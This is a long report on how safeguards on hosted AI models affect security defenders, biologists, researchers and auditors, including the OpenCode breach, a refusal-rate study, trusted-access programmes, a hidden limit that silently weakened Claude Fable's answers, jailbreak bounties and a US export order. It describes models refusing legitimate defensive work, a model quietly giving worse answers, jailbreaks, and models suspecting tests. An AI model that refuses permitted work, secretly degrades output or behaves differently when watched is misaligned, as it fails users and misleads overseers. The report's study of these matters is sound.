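OpenCode, which makes a popular open-source programming tool, also runs Console, a web service that stores the API keys teams use to access models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 16 October an intruder got into an old system that the company was shutting down. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the breach affected 1.4 per cent of Console users, whose keys may have leaked.

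Some users then found charges on their accounts, in several cases for more than $1,000. OpenCode called the incident a large-scale distillation attack. Some experts doubted that label because nobody had shown what the thieves used the keys for, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

Attackers kept trying to get into OpenCode's systems for 48 hours, and the team ran its own AI agents to keep up. The models helped at first but began refusing when the team started analysing malicious code. OpenCode had applied to OpenAI's Daybreak programme before the attack, and Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity* says the approval arrived during the attack by pure coincidence. Dax Raad, a co-founder, said the looser safeguards of the Blue tier helped the team investigate.

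Meanwhile, the thieves could use the same companies' models on other people's accounts without paying. For part of that weekend, they probably faced the same safeguards as the company they had robbed.

The Mint article, by Yale law students Dagher and Xiao, proposes an emergency line run with the US government. An organisation under attack would get monitored access to models without safeguards for perhaps 72 hours. The government could check callers against the nearly 7,800 critical-infrastructure organisations that already use the federal cybersecurity agency's free scanning service, and lying to an agency is a crime. The identity check is the hard part, because anyone who wants an unrestricted model could claim to be under attack. A hospital already on the agency's list would pass easily, but a young software company like OpenCode might not be on it.

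### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse legitimate requests from defenders. It used 2,390 requests from a national competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, refused 291 of them, or 12.2 per cent. Claude refused most often, at 19.5 per cent, and Llama least, at 6.6 per cent. Refusal rates varied more between tasks than between models.

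| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Securing a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5 per cent of the time, against 11.2 per cent for the rest. These rates and the overall refusal rate imply that only about 5 per cent of requests contained such words, so matching on those words could explain fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. The researchers also found that a request's general meaning predicted refusal much better than particular words did.

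The models refused 21.8 per cent of defenders' requests that mentioned authorization or the competition, compared with 11.6 per cent of the others. When the researchers removed the claim from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them up. Anthropic's reviewers worried that Fable 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims too readily, so newer models may behave differently.

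These figures are a poor guide to current models. The study also identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, and it counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. The zero for log analysis is the most misleading for anyone planning for an attack. Hugging Face was also analyzing a log, but that log was full of working attack commands.

Refusals do more harm when an AI agent works alone, because the agent may stop where a person could rephrase the request or do the step by hand. If each step of a task had an independent 12.2 per cent chance of refusal, an agent would complete 20 steps without a refusal only about 7 per cent of the time. Real refusals cluster on the same kinds of step, so an agent would complete some tasks without a refusal and fail others every time.

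In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the time defenders lose when safeguards built for the general public block security work. He argues that the penalty used to be worth accepting because hosted models were far better than open ones, but is becoming less so. He also says that attackers avoid the penalty entirely, which is true of those who use open models but not of all attackers, since the espionage group of 2025 used Claude.

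Professional testers complain about inconsistency as well as refusals. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), people in the industry say that even vetted users can get a full answer one day and a shortened one or a refusal on another. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says in the article that this matters because it is almost impossible to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous until someone tries to reproduce it, since the faulty code may be unreachable or need a rare configuration.

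A team building an open-source tool called OpenWorker had a similar experience when it reviewed its own code. *Open models open harnesses open security* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code, running Fable 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, both refused, Codex after mapping the possible lines of attack. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Anthropic has allowed searches for flaws in source code since Fable 5.1 came out, so Claude might now do more of this review.

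### What hosted models have found for defenders

Defenders have also benefited greatly from hosted models. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that Claude Mythos Preview had found, although according to *Issue #5* (2026), an April newsletter, sources gave conflicting figures for Mozilla. The Glasswing partners found their first 10,000 serious flaws in a month, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. In June 2026, 21 organisations publicly reported about 1,500 high-severity or critical vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*.

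Large counts like these are weak evidence of how much safer anyone is. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the research firm VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery, and that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, which is roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities. Glasswing's findings, by then more than 23,000, had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack. Some of the rest may be waiting for repairs, and some may be in private code that never gets a public entry. There may have been few attacks because the flaws were unimportant or because defenders fixed them in time, and VulnCheck's count doesn't show which.

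A review by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, is better evidence of quality. They ran leading models, including OpenAI's, over 27 software projects. OpenAI reports that the projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent, or about 84, as genuine. That rate covers only the findings they had assessed, but it is encouraging for volunteers who maintain free software, because false reports waste their time.

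Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. Its researchers directed the work and tested each finding on real systems. MikroTik released patches, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already seen. That makes this the clearest of these successes, although it was small.

Most organisations will benefit only when they install the repairs. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports an ENISA survey in which 45 per cent of companies that manage computer systems for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. A hospital that relies on such a company might improve its security more by asking about the company's patching than by buying access to a stronger model.

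### Testing real tasks and applying early

Suppose the hospital has three IT staff, one of whom is the security analyst. She can start by collecting tasks from the past year, such as a suspicious attachment, a day of firewall logs and a script found on a ward computer. She then gives each one to the hosted model the hospital would use in an emergency, through the same account and product. The set should include real attack material, in a form that can't run, because ordinary logs probably won't trigger the safeguards.

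One attempt per task is too few to show how often a model refuses. A model that refuses a request one time in ten will answer it ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time. Bianco recommends tracking refusal rates continuously, which also detects changes when a provider adjusts its safeguards. Testers should record which model answered, since a fallback model's reply can look normal.

It makes sense for an analyst to apply for vetted access before sending anything malicious, because a run of blocked requests from an unvetted account can look like an attack. Delangue mentions the risk of a provider flagging a defender's account. Repeating her tests after approval is also useful, since vetting doesn't remove every refusal.

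Waiting until an attack to apply is risky. Anthropic aims to review applications for its lowest tier in two days, which is as long as the attack on OpenCode lasted. Some applicants wait much longer. ENISA spent months trying to get access to OpenAI's models, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. The application also asks for secure sign-in methods, which are much easier to set up while the hospital still trusts its own computers.

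If the hospital would call in an outside firm after a break-in, as many small organisations do, the analyst should ask that firm the same questions. The firm may already have vetted access and a tested fallback, which could save the hospital most of this work.

### Choosing and checking a local model

Vetted access can fail or end without much warning. The European Commission seems to expect this. Its planned guidance on access to cyber-capable models will include measures for when a provider or a foreign government withdraws access, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. An open-weight model running on a hospital's own machines avoids this problem.

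GLM-5.2 is too large for most small organisations to run. TensorFeed gives its size as 744 billion parameters, which need about 372 gigabytes of memory even at four bits each. One reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure suggested running it on four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers, with 128 gigabytes each. *Issue #5* describes a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that runs on a single consumer graphics card and matches Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tests of agent work. Another reader asked whether this model could usefully analyse an attack like the one on Hugging Face. A good score on general tests wouldn't show this, so the hospital would have to try the model on its own tasks.

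| Fallback | Rough cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B on one consumer graphics card | A few thousand dollars for the computer | Much weaker than the largest open models |
| Compressed GLM-5.2 on four Spark computers | About $16,000 at the 2025 launch price | Slow, and less accurate than the full version |
| GLM-5.2 on a rented server with eight H200 chips | About $2,500 for three days or $25,000 a month | Someone else owns the machine, and one may not be free when needed |
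| GLM-5.2 hosted by another company | About $40 for a log like Hugging Face's | The log leaves the building |

The last figure assumes the model reads and writes 5,000 tokens for each of 17,000 events, at the average price the UK's AI Security Institute paid in its simulated attacks. For a small hospital, the cheapest sensible arrangement is probably to run the small model on its own computer and have an account with a company that rents large servers. It should set up that account in advance, because a new customer may not be able to rent eight chips on a weekend night. Staff time will probably cost more than either the computer or the rented servers.

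An analyst who runs a model locally could download an altered copy, so she should get the file from the developer's page and compare its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone has modified the file. This doesn't protect her against a flaw that the developer planted. Sherman (2026) accepts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that Chinese models could contain such backdoors, but points out that an American ban on them would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused its requests. If the hospital's rules exclude Chinese models, it could test an American one such as gpt-oss or Inkling.

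A defender at a hospital can limit the damage from a bad model by controlling what it can access. A model that reads copies of logs on a machine with no internet connection can't send them anywhere or change the hospital's systems. It can still give a wrong answer, either by mistake or because the attacker misled it. Log entries often contain text the attacker wrote, which can include instructions aimed at any AI that reads them. Hosted models have the same weakness, so a person should check important findings against the original log with either kind of model.

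The fallback also has to survive the attack. Hugging Face had to rebuild several of its machines after the break-in. If the hospital keeps its local model on the same network as the systems it would need to investigate, it may lose both.

### Deciding what may leave, and rehearsing the switch

During an attack on a hospital, someone will want to paste the whole log into whichever AI model will process it. The log may contain passwords and patients' names, and a hosted provider may store it for 30 days. The hospital should therefore decide beforehand what staff may send to an outside model. Staff can safely send published vulnerability notices. If the log contains passwords, the hospital can change them before sending it, which makes them much less sensitive. Patient records should stay within the hospital unless its contract with the provider covers them.

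Undisclosed flaws need similar care. The technical director of Crowdfense, which trades in undisclosed vulnerabilities, told InternetUA's source that his team mostly uses hosted models to reverse-engineer programs, but does its vulnerability research on local systems to keep the material under its control. Such a flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A software supplier might hold information that valuable, though a hospital rarely does.

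Hugging Face could switch models during the attack because hosting open models is its business. Forrester's *An AI security facepalm* notes that Hugging Face's staff still had to make serious decisions about governance and their supply chain during the incident. Bianco thinks the switch delayed their response. Most hospitals would need longer, and some would have to find out, outside working hours, who is allowed to approve a Chinese model.

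A team can answer such questions in advance by rehearsing. The analyst can take the log of an old incident, pretend that the hosted model has started to refuse, and time how long it takes to get a usable answer from the fallback. Because she already knows what happened, she can count what the fallback missed. Someone else on the team should run the second rehearsal, in case she is away during an attack.

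## Getting access for research and evaluation

A hospital can finish an investigation with whichever model will answer, but researchers often have less choice. Someone studying Claude Fable can't switch to GLM, and a biologist may need the one model that is good enough for her work. A more helpful filter would solve the biologist's problem, but other researchers face different ones. Some AI researchers have worked under a limit they couldn't see, people who test safeguards risk losing their accounts, and outside evaluators have questions they can't answer with an ordinary account.

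### Biologists and the trusted programmes

Since its retuning in August, Fable's biology filter still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. R&D World noted that Anthropic published the relative reduction in blocks but no absolute error rate. A laboratory therefore can't predict how many of its questions will get through.

Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, so its results give an idea of what the filter blocks. Anthropic had it design proteins that bind tightly to chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs, and two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, nearly half of the designs worked across 12 targets, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent.

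The gap between Mythos and the models that biologists can freely use may be smaller than this suggests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a later protein-design test on which Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6. Anyone can use Opus 5.5, although its ordinary safeguards may lower its score. A laboratory that never gets into a trusted programme probably loses little on this task, but it could lose much more on a problem that Anthropic didn't test.

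Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals a version of Mythos whose biology safeguards allow research and development, while its other safeguards stay on. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government, but R&D World reported that the company had not identified which part of the government was involved. In September, only some American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic's announcements only outline the entry conditions: applicants must work professionally in the life sciences and pass its vetting.

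The 30-day retention rule applies here too. When Anthropic announced an exemption for customers with zero retention, it mentioned only its cybersecurity programme. A drug company with an unpatented molecule should ask whether it can get the same exemption before it sends anything.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations its mainline models for biology. Those that need its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, must apply separately. Applicants must prove their identity, their employer and their authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The organisation must also attest that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person who oversees the access, and it must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

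The contract puts most of the risk on the customer. Members may use the programme only for the research described in their approved application, and OpenAI may suspend them at its sole discretion without a refund. If a student breaks the terms using the laboratory's login and someone sues OpenAI over it, the university has to cover the cost, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this. A university probably already has the required policies, but a start-up with three employees may have to write them to get access. A biologist without an institution has nobody to sign for her, though both companies accept individuals into the lower tiers of their cybersecurity programmes.

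OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another way for select institutions with existing service agreements to get access. They apply through their account representative, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls along with the intended use. If approved, they may get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block anything associated with weapons.

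It is hard to judge how much these programmes help, because the companies' announcements don't say how many organisations have been admitted. Anthropic said in August that it had enrolled its "first participants", and OpenAI's application form and help page give no figure. Daybreak, by comparison, has thousands of members. If a life-science programme had only a dozen members, it would be a pilot, and most biologists would be right to plan without it.

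Researchers can get funding to use AI more easily than they can get permission for restricted access. In August Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 subscriptions, free or discounted for a year, and up to $50,000 in credits per project. But the biology filter still applies to those subscriptions, and Anthropic says it can't extend access to non-public models through the credit programme. A doctoral student could have plenty of free use of Opus but still be unable to ask Fable about the toxin she is studying for her thesis.

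Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* reports that Anthropic flagged and stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons, which is a good reason to check more than a scientist's credentials. The same article describes Anthropic's own biology laboratory near San Francisco, so Anthropic does research in a field where it also decides which other laboratories get its best model. The government's part in the programme may reassure American applicants that Anthropic won't favour itself, but it offers less reassurance to a laboratory in Brazil.

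### A limit that users could not see

On 9 June 2026, readers of Fable 5's 319-page system card found a paragraph about requests to help develop frontier language models. Fable would keep answering these requests but give worse answers, without telling the user. For hacking and biology requests, it openly fell back to a weaker model.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, preserved the original wording. Anthropic could limit the model by changing the prompt, adjusting its internal activations as it worked, or adding a small set of retrained weights. The limit covered tasks such as designing AI chips and building the systems that prepare and run large training jobs. Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03 per cent of traffic. Most users would never have encountered it, but it might have constantly affected a team that builds training systems.

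Anthropic gave separate reasons for having a limit and for hiding it. It worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky models without equal safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a written ban is least likely to stop the people most willing to break it.

Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one would have had to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

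The critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic let itself use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz defended Anthropic's wish to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, but called the hidden version a serious mistake.

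Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the release. Claude's apps now send flagged requests to an Opus model and notify the user each time, while the API gives customers a reason for the refusal. A spokesperson warned that, with the change, users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. The limit itself stayed in place. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it, and Howard's objection applies equally to a visible limit.

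For a researcher, though, the difference between a visible and a hidden limit is large. Suppose she tests Fable on 200 programming tasks, and 40 of them trigger the hidden limit. Fable would normally solve 60 per cent of the tasks, but it solves only 30 per cent of those that trigger the limit. She would see 108 successes, or 54 per cent. If a rival model scored 57 per cent, she would wrongly conclude that it was better. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because more runs reduce only random error, and the hidden limit would lower Fable's score every time. With a visible fallback, she could set the 40 tasks aside and report 60 per cent on the other 160.

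The numbers are invented. The problem is worse when a researcher uses the model as an assistant. She might ask Fable to code two training methods and then compare their results. If the classifier flagged only one method as frontier development, the other could perform better because its code was better. She would have no sign of this, and she couldn't check against an unrestricted Fable because only Anthropic had one.

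Secretly weakening a model would also have harmed safety research. Outsiders measure how well models do AI research partly to learn how soon AI might speed up its own development, and a weakened model would have made that look further away. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that companies should therefore take guarantees about how they run a model as seriously as published rules for its behaviour. Without such a guarantee, a researcher who gets a poor answer can't be sure whether the model failed or its provider interfered, even if interference is very rare.

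### People who test the safeguards

To test a chatbot's safeguards, a researcher has to send it the kinds of requests a misuser would send, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid such requests without permission. If she sends 500 harmful requests from one account, she looks much like an abuser, and the provider may close the account. She may also fear a lawsuit for breach of contract or under American anti-hacking law.

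Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. One co-author, the illustrator Reid Southen, had lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it reproduced scenes from films. The paper asked companies for two promises. One was a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue over research done in good faith that followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Some companies already promised something similar to security researchers, but kept the sole right to judge whether someone had acted in good faith.

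Under a technical safe harbour, a company would also not punish such researchers by suspending their accounts. This is harder to do because the company first has to know who the researchers are. Longpre and colleagues suggested that an independent body, such as a university, could approve researchers beforehand. Alternatively, companies could explain suspensions and offer a proper appeal.

Criminals might pose as researchers. The legal promise carries little of this risk, because a criminal who followed the disclosure rules would have to tell the company about the flaw he meant to exploit. The technical promise carries more, because closing accounts is one of the provider's last defences. For that reason, approving researchers in advance seems the better of the two suggestions. It resembles the trusted-access programmes, except that someone other than the company would vet the researchers.

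Researchers asked for an exemption from the ban in US copyright law on getting around technical protections, but in October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from AI companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. The focus has therefore been on what companies promise.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, is about reporting flaws in AI after someone finds them. Software security has standard reports, established deadlines and a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but AI had nothing comparable. Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for AI flaws with rules for testers, disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and include a legal safe harbour, and a central system for passing reports to every company affected.

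Sharing flaw reports through a central body matters because models from different companies often have the same weaknesses. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere developed a jailbreak on open models and found that it also worked, to varying degrees, on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. A researcher who reported such a flaw to only one company would leave the others exposed. But sharing reports more widely makes a leak more likely, so the central body would have to limit who sees the details of the worst flaws.

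Companies now pay for some outside testing. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes bug bounty programmes, run through HackerOne, that cover flaws in its classifiers as well as ordinary security flaws. The company also has a public vulnerability disclosure policy with a reporting form. In 2025 it offered invited testers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its safeguards against weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI offered the same sum that year for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5's biology safeguards, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

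A bounty gives testers permission and money, but only for the flaws that the company wants to hear about. A bounty for jailbreaks won't cover someone who suspects that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English, though that is probably an important finding. Secrecy makes sense when a finding would help someone make a weapon, but less so for studies of bias or privacy, where the public needs to know the results. Independent researchers still need the safe harbour for such studies, and should get written permission for any that would break the terms.

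### What an ordinary account cannot show

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors can't answer some important questions with only black-box access, which lets them send requests to a model and read its answers.

Testing a model with prompts can't rule out harmful responses, partly because there are so many possible prompts. If an auditor tries 1,000 harmful prompts and none succeeds, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar prompts would succeed. If users sent 10 million such prompts, up to 30,000 could still succeed. The test also doesn't cover kinds of prompts she didn't think of. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts just ten fragments long.

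With white-box access, the auditor can work with the model's weights and read its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it runs. She can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, and use them to search for failures instead of guessing. She can also fine-tune the model to find out whether it can do things it normally refuses to do, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues use the term grey-box access for intermediate cases, where the developer reveals only part of this information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.

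Black-box access also makes it hard to tell which part of a system caused a behavior. An outsider who gets a refusal may not know whether it came from the model's training or a separate filter. OpenAI could find out for GPT-5.6 Sol by switching the filter off.

The argument for giving auditors access to more than a model's outputs has grown stronger now that models sometimes suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always voice such awareness. Its researchers looked for signs of it in the model's activations and tried suppressing them, which an auditor with an ordinary account cannot do because they see only the model's text.

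Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have access to training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests, which they call outside-the-box access. An auditor who can search the training data can check whether it contained her test questions, since a model that saw them in training may score well from memory. She can also use the developer's test results to find weak points, which saves time when she has only a few weeks.

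Developers' main objection is security. Anyone who steals the weights gets the whole model, and every extra copy or login gives thieves another chance. Even partial access can expose parts of a model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that one complete layer of two small OpenAI models could be recovered for under $20, using details that the API returned with its answers. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs.

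That is a good argument against giving the public such details, but a weaker one against giving them to a few auditors. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors can run their analyses on the developer's computers without downloading the weights, much as Shevlane proposed for users. For the most sensitive work, auditors can work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Financial auditors read confidential accounts under contracts that forbid them to pass anything on, and the same kind of contract could protect trade secrets such as training data.

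A better objection to deeper access is the work it requires. Someone has to build tools that let auditors run their own analyses safely, and the developer's engineers will be busy just before a release. Deeper access also may not answer the auditors' questions, since researchers still can't reliably interpret most of what happens inside a large model. But a developer that wants outsiders to trust its tests should at least publish what access the testers had and for how long, as Casper and colleagues recommend. Without those details, readers can't tell whether "tested by outside experts" means a month with the safeguards off or an afternoon with the public app.

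### What evaluators get before a release

Government institutes get more access than the public does. In April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* that it had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain so that they could test its hacking skills and safeguards. The British institute tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for hacking ability, the strength of their safeguards, their behaviour, and how far outsiders could monitor their reasoning.

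In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic said it had given the two institutes early versions of its classifiers, the classifiers' scores, internal documentation, and models with the safeguards on and off. This goes well beyond black-box access and lets testers test the model separately from its filters. The list did not include the model's weights, so the institutes probably couldn't run most of the white-box analyses that Casper and colleagues had in mind.

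How long evaluators have access matters as much as how deep that access is. The British institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 during a brief initial access period. With another month, it might have finished the jailbreak or got stuck, and the public would have learned something useful either way.

Private evaluators also take part, including Frontier Design and METR, which measures how well models can work on their own. What they cover depends on which risks the developer lets them assess. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment of Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic gave third parties a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as its ability to act autonomously, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. Anthropic had used specialist testers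 and an exercise with PhD-level biologists, but it organised that work and drew the conclusion itself.

Biological risk should not be left out. Anthropic had called its judgement on Mythos 5's biological abilities "much less clear" than for earlier models, and the critique objects that the later assessment relied largely on subjective evidence. Few outsiders could check the assessment, because the public version of the model blocks the relevant questions. Anthropic could give an institute with the right clearance the model without safeguards, its test data and enough computing time to repeat the tests.

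An evaluator negotiating for access does best to request only what the research question requires, since asking for everything gives the developer an easy reason to refuse. Many questions need only an ordinary account. Evaluators can use open-weight models to answer some deeper questions about AI in general, but not about a particular closed model.

| Research question | Least access that can answer it | Who can usually get it |
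|---|---|---|
| How often does a hosted model turn away harmless requests? | An ordinary account, if the provider discloses every block and fallback | Any customer |
| Can someone get past its safeguards? | An ordinary account, plus written permission to test | Bounty participants, hired testers, government institutes |
| How much does it help with professional virology or drug design? | A version with looser biology filters | Vetted laboratories |
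| Does the protection come from the model's training or from the filter? | The same model with the filter on and off | The developer, government institutes, some hired testers |
| What could the model do if someone removed its refusals? | Fine-tuning, or a version that the developer has trained not to refuse | The developer and evaluators it chooses; anyone with the hardware, for open weights |
| Does it suspect a test without saying so? | Its activations | The developer; anyone with the hardware, for open weights |
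| Does a rare input set off dangerous behaviour? | Gradients and weights, which can find such an input but can't prove that none exists | The developer; anyone with the hardware, for open weights |
| Had the model seen the test questions in training? | A search of the training data | The developer; anyone, if it published the data |
| Will another team get the same result in three years? | A saved copy of the weights | Anyone who keeps a copy of an open model |

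## Limits set by governments

A company that runs a hosted model normally decides who may use it, but a government can overrule the company. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Anthropic released them. Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone.

### The week of the shutdown

Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing the model that week, and its researchers found a way around the safeguards.

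*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the problem. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

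Around 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign national in the United States. American citizens and permanent residents could still use the models, but many of Anthropic's staff could not.

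Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it disabled both models for all customers by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### What Amazon's researchers found

The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that defenders need exactly this kind of help from AI models, and that the government's response was out of proportion to the findings.

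Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all the models asked to write the exploit, at least eight, succeeded. Kimi K2.7 can be downloaded, so the order did not keep this ability from hackers in Beijing or elsewhere.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result is specific enough for others to check. It is also hard to reconcile with officials' claim, reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If they had, the best example should have been something that the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could not do. However, the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report and does not show what the technique might have produced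 on harder software.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said publicly that a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said that officials had given it no details in their first call.

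Officials were also worried about who already had Mythos. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when asked. The company named in press accounts denied any link to China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the order to suspected Chinese access to Mythos.

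Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not address this second worry. An organisation that already had Mythos 5 had little need for a jailbreak, because Anthropic had lifted some of the model's safeguards. The government's later decisions fit this worry better than the one about jailbreaks, since it let selected organisations have Mythos back while still barring Fable, the version with the stronger filters. Officials could check a list of organisations but not the general public.

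Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that CAISI does this kind of assessment. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly of even the old safeguards, so it is unclear what the evaluation found.

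### The experts' letter and the encryption precedent

Security experts began circulating a protest letter within two days. The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), organised by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, asked Lutnick to lift the controls. More than 80 people signed it, by Reuters' count. They argued that a model must recognise insecure code to write secure code, so this ability should not count as an offensive skill. They also wrote that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and that the order therefore took tools from defenders while their adversaries kept improving.

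The signatories disagreed about whether the government should regulate AI at all. If it did, they wanted scientific tests, a democratic process for making the rules, and time for companies to fix problems.

Their letter is convincing about Amazon's findings but less convincing in its claim that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. A month later, the strongest closed models could write full exploits for the Chrome flaws, but no open model was known to do so. Stamos himself said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous chain of attacks.

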